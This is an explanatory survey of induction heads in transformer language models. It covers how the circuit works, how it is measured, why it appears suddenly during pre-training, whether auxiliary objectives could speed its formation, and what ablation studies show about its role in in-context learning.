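# Auxiliary pre-training objectives for induction circuits in language models

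## The induction circuit and the idea of training for it

An induction circuit is a small group of components inside a language model that continues repeated sequences. When the current word or word fragment has occurred earlier in the text, the circuit finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever came after it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the circuit in very small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found the circuit in models of every size, provided they had more than one layer. The models in both papers were trained on ordinary text prediction, with no separate objective for repetition.

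An auxiliary pre-training objective adds to or changes the ordinary pre-training goal to promote a particular ability or internal structure. Researchers have asked whether such an objective could make induction circuits form earlier, or make them stronger or more numerous.

### Tokens, loss and attention heads

Language models process text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that can be whole words or pieces of words. The surname Dursley, for instance, may come out as three tokens: "D", "urs" and "ley". During pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token at every position. The training procedure, gradient descent, nudges the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) in whatever direction lowers the next-token loss:

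L_next = −(1/T) · Σ log p(actual next token | all tokens so far)

The sum runs over the T positions in the text. A model that gave probability 1 to every actual next token would have a loss of zero, and each token given a probability of one half adds log 2, about 0.69, to the sum. The formula has no term for the model's internal structure, so gradient descent can build an induction circuit if doing so lowers the loss, but the objective does not otherwise favor one.

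A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text, and each layer adds information to those vectors. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. The tutorial chapter *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) describes the two sets of weights in each head. The query-key circuit determines how much the current position attends to each earlier one, and the output-value circuit determines how the attended token affects the model's prediction.

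The head computes a query vector from the current position t and a key vector from each position j up to and including t. It takes the dot product of the query and each key to get a match score, then rescales the scores into attention weights α(t, j), which are positive and sum to 1. It then passes the vector at each position j through the output-value weights, averages the results using the weights α(t, j), and adds that average to the vector at position t. A training objective can therefore train where a head attends without training what it writes, and a head can attend to the right position but write the wrong information.

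### The circuit on "a b c a b"

In the five-token text a b c a b, the next token is c if the pattern holds. The circuit predicts c in three steps.

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from every position to the position just before it and records which token was there. Position 3, which holds c, now also carries the mark "previous token: b". Position 2 carries "previous token: a", and so on along the text.
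2. An induction head, in a later layer, works at position 5, the second b. Its query encodes the current token, b, and its keys encode the marks that the previous-token head left behind. Only position 3 has a matching mark, so nearly all the attention goes there. This step is prefix matching.
3. The induction head's output-value circuit takes the token at position 3, which is c, and raises the logit of c, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This step is inductive copying.

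One position earlier, at the second a, the same steps lead to b. Demidov and Goswami also describe later work by Aditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz, Andrew Saxe and colleagues, who divided the circuit in much the same way, into carrying the previous token forward, matching, and copying.

The link between the first two steps is called key composition, or K-composition, because the earlier head's output alters the key that the later head matches against. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, where the previous-token head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) feeds the induction head 5.5.

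The circuit needs two layers because, before any attention has taken place, the vector at position 3 holds information about c but not b, so a head at the second b has nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this explanation and studies the mechanism in about the smallest model that could contain it, with two layers, one attention head in each, and no other processing layers. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites a formal proof by Sanford and colleagues that a single ordinary transformer layer cannot implement induction heads. Both heads in the circuit are ordinary attention heads that develop these roles during training.

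The circuit is useful because its rule works for any a and b. Olsson and colleagues contrast this rule with a memorised table of which tokens tend to follow which. The name Dursley may appear rarely or never in a model's training data, yet after one occurrence in a novel the circuit can supply "urs" after "D". The circuit can also repeat whole passages, since each token it copies becomes the current token for the next step. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat".

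The three-step account is simpler than what researchers find in practice. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, points out that the term has two definitions. One is a mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. The other is the behaviour of continuing repeated random tokens, which Olsson and colleagues adopted as their definition because the weights of large models are much harder to analyse. A head can meet the behavioural definition without using the three-step mechanism.

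*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the simple three-step account using causal scrubbing, which replaces the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. The three-step account explained 35% of the loss. A somewhat more general account explained 89%, because the heads were also using information from several routes besides the previous-token heads and the raw tokens. The result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that an objective based on the three-step account would push a model towards a simpler circuit than ordinary training produced here, and could lose whatever the extra routes contributed.

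### The prefix-matching score

Researchers usually find induction heads in a trained model by feeding it random tokens and then repeating them. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a word because that word would fit well in the next slot, which would look like induction. Among random tokens, only the repetition helps with prediction. The test remains in use. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) defines the heads by prefix matching and copying and finds them with a prefix-matching score.

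Suppose the input is r1, r2, …, rs followed by r1, r2, …, r(s−1), with all s tokens different. Position s+i then holds the second occurrence of ri, and the token that followed its first occurrence sits at position i+1. The score is the mean attention between these pairs of positions:

score = (1/(s−1)) · Σ α(s+i, i+1), for i = 1 to s−1

With s = 4 the input is r1 r2 r3 r4 r1 r2 r3. The relevant attention weights run from position 5 to 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.17 on this short input, and about 0.014 with s = 50, so longer sequences separate induction heads from the rest more sharply. (Demidov and Goswami's wording of the score has the attention going to tokens that *preceded* the earlier occurrence. Prefix matching requires the token that followed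 it.)

The score measures only where a head attends. A head can put 0.8 of its attention in the right place and still write nothing that helps the prediction, so copying has to be measured separately.

The number of induction heads found in a model also depends on the threshold used to count them. Olsson and colleagues found a clear group of heads that score well above chance, but the scores form a continuum with no natural line at which induction begins. A head that scores 0.5 counts as an induction head under a threshold of 0.3 but not under a threshold of 0.8. Counts are therefore comparable within a study that applies one threshold throughout, but not across papers that use different thresholds.

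### In-context learning and how to test for it

Induction heads attract interest largely because of their possible role in in-context learning, in which a model uses information or examples in the prompt to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. If they are right, a better induction circuit could improve in-context learning broadly, as well as the ability to repeat text.

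Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one. The other is how much the loss falls over the course of a text, since a model that uses context predicts later tokens better than early ones. Olsson and colleagues used the second measure. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th and averaged the result over many texts, so a more negative number means the model gains more from context. They call these positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

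One measure can improve without the other. A model that got better at repeating names within a document would show a larger fall in loss, but might be no better at translating from three examples. When a training method is said to "improve in-context learning", it is worth checking which measure improved.

Few-shot tasks also differ in whether literal copying could solve them. In an extractive task, such as finding the date of a meeting in a passage, the answer appears in the prompt, so the model can copy it. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as "slow" given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:". An induction head would then have to do something beyond literal copying, or other components would have to produce the answer.

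The standard way to find out which components a model relies on is ablation, in which researchers disable a component in a trained model and see what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual attention heads. But ablation can't show whether a model would have been better with more induction heads, or with the same heads earlier in training. An auxiliary objective raises these questions, and answering them requires new training runs.

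### Adding a term to the loss

The most direct version of the proposal adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_next + λ · L_aux

L_aux falls as the desired structure or behaviour gets stronger, and λ sets how much it contributes to the total loss. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary pre-training. If λ is very large, gradient descent will sacrifice accuracy on real text to reduce L_aux. For example, L_aux could be 1 minus the prefix-matching score of one chosen head. A score of 0.8 then gives L_aux = 0.2, which adds 0.02 to the total loss when λ = 0.1. Gradient descent can reduce this term because attention weights change smoothly as the model's weights change. It could not use a count of heads that score above a threshold, because the count stays flat and then jumps.

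*Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020), a precedent from outside the study of induction, used an auxiliary loss to steer the heads in each layer towards simple patterns chosen in advance. It reported faster convergence and better results on downstream tasks. Its main example was RoBERTa, which sees the text on both sides of a gap, whereas the models in which Olsson and colleagues studied induction predict each token only from the text before it. So steering attention with an auxiliary loss can help, but this result is little evidence about whether induction is a good pattern to steer towards.

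Proponents hope that training for the induction circuit will shorten training and make research easier. The circuit appears rather suddenly after a stretch of ordinary training, and a model that had it sooner could start benefiting sooner. If the circuit were present from near the start, researchers could also study it, and whatever develops on top of it, without first doing the training that normally comes before. The possible saving in training time is limited because models form the circuit anyway. Unless the extra objective also makes the final circuit better, it can save at most the time before the circuit would have formed by itself, minus the time the extra term adds.

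A contributor to an online discussion forum proposed a looser version of the idea. They noticed that separate training runs keep producing structures such as induction heads, compared this to parallel evolution, and wondered why every run should repeat the search. They suggested that perhaps one could start training with a guess at the right number of induction heads already in place. If the heads depend on simpler features that must form first, one could insert them after some initial training. Or one could guide gradient descent towards structures known to be useful, even when another direction would bring faster immediate improvement.

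These questions were posed without an experiment. The last is very close to an auxiliary loss, since adding λ · L_aux changes the direction of each training step in this way. The worry about simpler features is serious for all such schemes. An induction head has to match the current token against information written by another head, which works only if the two heads use compatible encodings, and a model's encodings are random at the start of training.

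Developers can encourage induction circuits in five ways. They can add a loss term that acts directly on attention. They can give some tokens, such as repeated ones, more weight in the next-token loss, or change the prediction target, such as to several future tokens at once. They can also change the training data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that how often and how reliably pairs of adjacent tokens repeat strongly affects whether induction heads form. Finally, developers can change the initial weights or the architecture. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, for example, adjusts attention with the aim of fitting induction into a single layer.

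## Why next-token training forms the circuit unaided

Ordinary training builds the circuit without an auxiliary objective, so the value of adding one depends on when the circuit would otherwise form and what delays it.

### The phase change

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in snapshots of their models from throughout training, using the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. (This reverses the sign of the measure described earlier, so a larger number now means more learning.) The difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms) at first, rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there until training ended. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Large models ended with about the same difference as small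 ones. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, never gained much from context.

Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. The loss curve, which usually falls steeply and then flattens out, also had a small bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster again. This was the only such break in training. Before the window, having more than about 50 tokens of context did not lower the loss any further. Afterwards, the loss kept falling with context well beyond that length. Olsson and colleagues called the episode a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They checked that no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with it, and it also appeared when they trained some of the small models on different text.

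They also looked at which tokens the models got better and worse at predicting in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel. The models improved a lot on the end of "The Dursleys", a sequence that occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Learning more English would not be expected to cause that mistake, so it is good evidence that the change was in copying.

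The timing supports Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads drive most in-context learning. The hypothesis relies on a looser kind of induction, in which a head finds something *similar* to the current token and promotes something similar to what came next. They found heads like this in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head copied repeated random tokens, as the strict definition requires, but also attended to the matching words in a passage given in English, French and German. Another handled invented lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category.

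The timing alone can't show that induction heads cause most in-context learning. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared during the phase change, but the large models had only about 15 snapshots to compare. The mechanism can also change while the difference in loss stays at 0.4 nats, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling and further gains from a lower base are harder to get. For auxiliary objectives, the most important alternative is that induction heads and the jump in in-context learning share a cause. The phase change might be when a model first learns to pass information between attention layers, which would allow many mechanisms besides induction. A loss term aimed narrowly at induction heads might then reproduce only some of the benefit. Olsson and colleagues did find that architectural changes that made induction easier also shifted the jump in in-context learning.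 This supports their hypothesis, most clearly in small models.

In the large models, the phase change came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, so forming the circuit earlier could by itself save at most roughly that fraction of training.

### What the circuit gains from text

Next-token training can produce a copying circuit because copying helps predict text that repeats earlier patterns. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) gives the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", where a natural next word is "Susie". A model could predict this by storing an association between "Granny" and "Susie" in its weights, or by looking up what followed "Granny" earlier in the text. There are far too many possible pairs to store, but one small lookup circuit can lower the loss on many tokens. How much it lowers the total loss depends on how many tokens repeat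 an earlier pattern.

In natural text the two strategies are hard to separate, so Gonon and colleagues built a task in which storage is useless. The context is a series of random vectors, drawn afresh each time. The last vector correlates with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model has to output a transformed version of the vector that followed that earlier one. The researchers trained transformers with 2 to 32 layers. Some training settings failed, but every model that solved the task had strong previous-token and induction heads, whose scores rose as the loss dropped sharply. So a need to look things up can produce the circuit without any of the other structure of language. The attention layers of one trained model were also general enough to reuse. When the researchers froze them and gave the model new input and output layers, it quickly learned to match handwritten characters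 to labels.

Real text offers this incentive only some of the time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* measures it in two ways. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, each of which is an opportunity to use induction. *Reliability* is the share of those opportunities in which the same token follows as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats (the second A, B, E and F), so frequency is 0.4. The second A is followed by B and the second E by F, as before, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence. Two of the four opportunities succeed, so reliability is 0.5.

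The researchers generated text from the token-pair statistics of web pages while forcing chosen values of frequency and reliability, then trained 60 small models, one for each combination. Induction heads failed to form when either value was too low. The fitted boundary is:

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

On this curve, the predicted prefix-matching score of the model's best head is one half. The required reliability is about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, about 0.37 at 0.1, and about 0.89 at 0.01. The boundary is gradual, and some weaker heads formed a little below it.

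Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first led to induction heads. This makes sense because a head that copies the earlier continuation after every repeated token will usually be wrong if reliability is 0.1. Adding repeated tokens to a text therefore may not help if their continuations vary.

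In further experiments on artificial languages, repetition alone wasn't enough for induction heads to form. When the underlying statistics made each token independent of the one before, no heads formed as measured by prefix matching, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures showed some induction-like behavior. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in the language that had both word categories and a few very common words alongside many rare ones, as natural languages do.

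### When the circuit appears

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* also gives a formula for the timing in natural text:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of weight updates before prefix-matching scores begin to climb, B is the number of sequences in each batch, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. With 512 such sequences, it gives about 780 updates but 407 million tokens. With a larger batch, the circuit therefore forms after fewer updates but more text. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues saw depends on their training set-up, and other set-ups can reach the same point after far fewer tokens.

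The fit covers 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and its predictions correlate with the observed token counts at 0.986. Model size had no significant effect, so testing an auxiliary objective on a small model may show how it would change the timing in a larger one. But the formula has no term for the learning rate or the kind of text, and the models trained for the study all used the same learning rate and web corpus, so the constant could differ under other learning rates or on other text.

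Models that formed induction heads earlier were not always better. With training fixed at a billion tokens and sequence length at 1,024, increasing the batch size up to 64 made induction heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again. An earlier phase change is therefore weak evidence of better training, though this doesn't show that early induction heads do harm, because batch size affects much more than induction.

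Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured how long small transformers take to learn a recall task. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with a query, so that after "A X B Y C Z B" the answer is Y. Small transformers usually solve this with an induction head. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and with the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplied this time by nearly five.

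This seems to conflict with the formula for natural text, where the circuit forms after fewer updates when sequences are longer. The reason is probably that extra length in the recall task adds only more pairs to search through, while in natural text it also adds more repetition and gives each update more tokens to learn from. Models trained on natural text in sequences of 4, 8 or 16 tokens formed no induction heads, and more than 95% of those sequences contained no repeated pair.

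Zucchet and colleagues then added repetition to the recall task in two ways. Repeating the query token within a sequence sped up learning by up to a factor of 4. Using two particular tokens as the query more often across the dataset sped it up by up to a factor of 2. Both figures come from tests on sequences without the added repetition, so the models had learned something that generalized. With too much repetition, however, they learned a shortcut. When the query token appears several times, so does the value paired with it, and a model can score well by choosing the most frequent value without matching it to the query, a strategy that fails on ordinary sequences.

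In natural text, by contrast, increasing the share of passages with a repeated pair made prefix-matching scores climb faster and higher, but did not significantly change when the climb began. Some of this disagreement may be due to differing definitions, since a steeper climb reaches a fixed accuracy sooner even if it starts at the same time.

### Simpler predictions come first

Models also tend to learn easier ways to lower the loss first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Every training sequence came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the sequence.

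In the sequence A B A B A B B A, from a language with only two tokens, A and B each occur four times, so a prediction based on token frequency gives B a probability of about one half. But B followed each of the three earlier A's. The best estimate from these pairs adds one to each token's count, to allow for the small sample, and gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. To compute this, a model needs a variant of the induction head that attends to *every* token that followed an earlier A, so that the copied tokens add up to a count.

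The models went through three stages. At first they gave all tokens equal probability. They then predicted from how often each token had occurred in the sequence, and stayed close to this strategy for a long time while the loss barely moved. Finally, they switched to predicting from pairs of consecutive tokens, and the loss dropped quickly. By the end, their attention patterns matched the induction circuit, with the first layer attending to the previous token. One-layer models never reached the third stage.

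The evidence suggests that the middle stage slows learning of the pair strategy. Edelman and colleagues trained other models on chains in which all tokens were equally common overall, so counting single tokens didn't help. These models learned the pair strategy much faster and largely skipped the plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Part of the delay therefore comes from a simpler solution that works well enough to weaken the pressure to learn a better one. Natural text has many such solutions, but the experiments used only two or three distinct tokens, so they can't show how much delay these solutions cause in natural text.

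### Why each part delays the others

The other source of delay is that each part of the circuit gets a strong training signal only when the other parts already work. A previous-token head writes information about the preceding token, which is useless until a later head reads it. The later head can't match on that information until it exists, and finding the right token achieves little until the model can copy it to the output.

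A toy model illustrates the effect. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers. Suppose that a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts, and that the gain from the circuit is their product, a·b·c. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each part grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

da/dt = b·c, db/dt = a·c, dc/dt = a·b

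If all three start at 0.01, they stay equal, and their common value x follows dx/dt = x². This gives x = 1/(100 − t), which reaches 1 at t = 99. At t = 90, each part is only 0.1 and the gain is 0.001. Almost all of the improvement comes in the last few time units, so the curve looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump, although the equations never change.

Now fix c at 1 from the start. The other two parts follow dx/dt = x, which is ordinary exponential growth, and they reach 1 at t = ln 100, or about 4.6. Partial help works too:

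| Starting point | Time until all parts reach 1 |
|---|---|
| All three at 0.01 | 99 |
| c at 0.1, the others at 0.01 | about 29 |
| c fixed at 1, the others at 0.01 | about 4.6 |
| b and c fixed at 1, a at 0.01 | about 1 |

This is the best theoretical case for an auxiliary objective, because helping only one part also speeds up the others. The speed-up depends heavily on the starting values. If all three parts start at 0.1, the wait is 9 time units without help and 2.3 with c fixed, so the speed-up falls from about twenty-one times to about four.

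Zucchet and colleagues derived a similar loop in their simplest model, which receives T random vectors and has to predict a fixed transformation of one of them. Attention starts evenly spread, so the relevant vector gets only 1/T of it, and the transformation is slow to learn. Attending to the right vector helps little until the model has partly learned the transformation. The resulting plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to T·√d/R, where d is the size of the vectors and R is the number of times the relevant one appears. Repetition within a sequence shortens the plateau because R copies give the relevant content R times as much attention at the start.

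*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* extends the analysis to a full induction circuit. The researchers studied a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to label an item from N item-label pairs, and proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe its training. Only three grew large: the strengths of previous-token attention in the first layer, matching in the second, and copying at the output. Training only those three was, if anything, slightly faster than training all 19.

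The three parts always emerge in reverse order, from the output back to the first layer.

1. Copying comes first. Even with untrained attention, the second layer passes on an average of everything in the context. The correct label is in there somewhere, so copying this average helps a little. The signal is proportional to 1/N, and copying takes a time proportional to N.
2. Matching comes next. An untrained first layer also averages, so each label carries only a faint trace of the item before it. Two weak averages now combine, the signal shrinks to 1/N², and the time grows with N².
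3. Previous-token attention comes last, but quickly, since the parts that depend on it are now in place.

The total wait therefore grows with the square of the number of pairs, close to the power of 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured in more ordinary transformers. The order in which the layers learn is less certain outside the simplified model. Edelman and colleagues also found in theory that the second layer learns first, but the evidence from their transformers was less clear, and Zucchet and colleagues saw both attention layers develop together.

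If this account is right, the long delay occurs because matching forms slowly when the signal from the first layer is weak. An objective that strengthened previous-token attention early in training should then remove one of the two factors of 1/N. This is an inference from the theory, which assumes idealized inputs and weights that start at zero.

### Supplying the parts during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, came closest to running the toy model on a real network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images and a third to label, from the same class as one of the first two. The labels were random for each sequence. The models soon reached 50% accuracy by picking one of the two labels in the context, and stayed there for a while. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

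The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced some of the circuit's computations with perfect versions from the first step onwards. With these computations clamped, the network had to learn only the rest.

- With the whole first-layer computation supplied, the sudden transition took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.
- With copying supplied, there was a short plateau and then a transition of about 50,000 iterations.
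- With previous-token attention and matching both supplied, so that only copying remained, the loss fell smoothly from the start.
- With the first layer and copying supplied, so that only matching remained, the fall was also close to smooth.

As the toy model predicts, the sudden jump comes from parts that have to develop together, and it largely disappears when only one is left to learn. Singh and colleagues concluded that the interaction of the circuit's three parts causes the jump. Copying could be the bottleneck in their experiments, although earlier work had tended to treat it as easy. Using more image classes slowed matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

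Clamping helps much more than a loss term could, because it supplies a finished computation, while a loss term only pushes the weights towards one. Some of the clamps also made the task easier by keeping apart signals that a normal network has to learn to separate. The speed-ups from clamping are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a loss term could achieve than to a forecast of it.

Some results are also discouraging for simple auxiliary objectives. When Singh and colleagues supplied only the attention pattern of one previous-token head, without the rest of the first layer's computation, the loss curve hardly changed, possibly because their sequences had just five tokens. In sequences that short, even an untrained head puts a quarter to a half of its attention on the previous token at the positions that matter, so there was little to gain. The same help might achieve more in a long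 context, but none of these studies tested that. Forcing every head in the first layer to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads would otherwise have helped with copying.

The worry about compatible encodings between layers was also justified. The researchers copied the first layer of a trained network into a new one and froze it. The new network's second layer learned much faster when both networks had started from the same random weights than when they had started from different ones.

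The number of heads had a smaller effect. A network with only one working head in its second layer still learned the task almost perfectly, but somewhat later than the network with all eight. The extra heads helped the circuit form sooner, even though the finished network hardly needed them.

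## What induction heads contribute to a trained model

The small network that Singh and colleagues trained hardly needed its extra induction heads after training. If the same is true of large language models, training for more of these heads would do little beyond making induction start earlier in training. The best evidence comes from disabling induction heads in ordinarily trained models, and the results depend heavily on the task and on which other heads are disabled at the same time.

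### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled attention heads in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and disabled the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average output on unrelated text. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

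Their first tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In one, the prompt labelled four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters were random. After ten examples, the model had to label a new sequence. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

| Heads disabled | Llama-3-8B accuracy | InternLM2-20B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
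| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 51.5% | 72.5% |

When Crosbie and Shutova removed 1% of heads, the largest drop was 31.6 percentage points, in Llama-3-8B. Removing 3% caused drops of up to 39.8 points.

Other tasks used pairs of words, with a fruit followed by an animal labeled "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession labeled "Bar". For the query "mango shark", no example in the prompt contained "mango", so the model couldn't look up the same word. Llama-3-8B's accuracy still fell from 99.4% to 69.4% when the model lost its top 3% of heads. This fits the looser, similarity-based induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

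Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This did roughly as much damage as disabling the heads in Llama-3-8B, and usually more in InternLM2-20B. So the heads' contribution depends on where they attend. But the experiment can't show what they do with the information. A head that reads the earlier labels could be copying one of them or inferring the task.

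The effects varied more across language tasks. Models can do some of these tasks without any examples, so Crosbie and Shutova measured how much of the improvement from ten examples disappeared. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of the improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task the loss was 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On hate-speech detection, however, the effect of removing the top heads was not clearly different from that of removing random ones.

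These percentages can make a small change look large. If examples raise accuracy from 85% to 90%, losing three points removes 60% of the benefit. When the researchers replaced the usual labels with "Foo" and "Bar", so that the model had to learn their meaning from the examples, Llama-3-8B beat chance on only three tasks. Removing 1% of heads lowered its performance on those three by around 20%, and removing 3% did not lower it further. This drop was smaller than the worst losses on the letter tasks.

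### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, came to a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find such heads, they used a method from Eric Todd and colleagues:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, and average each head's output.
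2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

A large rise means that the head's output signals to the rest of the model which task to perform, even though the examples no longer show it.

The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. Even so, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads in its model. Removing heads with high induction scores can therefore remove some that also carry information about the task.

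Yin and Steinhardt first removed each kind of head without sparing the other. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage, and the gap widened as models got larger. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

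The results reversed for the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

### Why the ablation results differ

The choice of measure explains much of the conflict between Yin and Steinhardt's result and the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues. Olsson and colleagues relied on the fall in loss, and copying repeated names and phrases increases that fall. But the choice of measure can't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who tested few-shot accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

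Part of that conflict probably comes from the overlap between the two kinds of head. Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from ablation, so some of the damage they found may have come from heads with both roles. However, excluding those heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did, could underestimate the contribution of induction, since some of them may be useful partly because of their induction behaviour.

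The tasks differed too. In the letter task, the answer is always a label that already appears in the prompt, and general knowledge doesn't help the model choose it. A head that attends to the label of a similar example and copies it could account for most of the performance. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 19 natural-language tasks, including abstractive ones, such as giving an antonym, that literal copying can't solve. Induction heads could matter a lot for tasks like the letter task and still have little effect on that average.

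Both studies may also miss heads that take over when the main ones are disabled. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used a model's weights to find a group of closely connected heads, including five known induction heads. Disabling those five removed 60.8% of the model's gain from in-context copying. Disabling the whole group removed nearly all of the gain, even though the other members did almost nothing when tested individually. Removing only the highest-scoring heads can therefore understate how much a model depends on induction.

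The importance of induction heads also varies with how a model gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two variants trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The "grown" variant started shallow and periodically duplicated a block of its layers, while the "looped" variant ran one block twice on every pass. Disabling induction heads hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in both variants than in the ordinary model, although function-vector heads remained important. The balance Yin and Steinhardt found between the two kinds of head may therefore differ in transformers built differently.

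The grown model also did about 7% better than the ordinary one on school mathematics problems with eight examples. Most of its strong induction heads came from heads that formed early and were then duplicated. This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants more induction heads, but duplicating a layer also copies everything else in it, so the improvement may have another cause.

### Heads that change roles

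Induction heads could also matter during training in ways that ablating a finished model can't detect. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through training and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that shifted from function-vector to induction behavior.

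Some heads' induction scores may fall during training because induction is a stepping stone, which the heads abandon once they learn something more effective. Or the heads may still perform induction alongside their function-vector role, and score lower only because their attention is spread over more uses. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation, because heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores still matter a great deal in the finished model. But some function-vector heads never showed much induction, so induction can't be a necessary stage for all of them.

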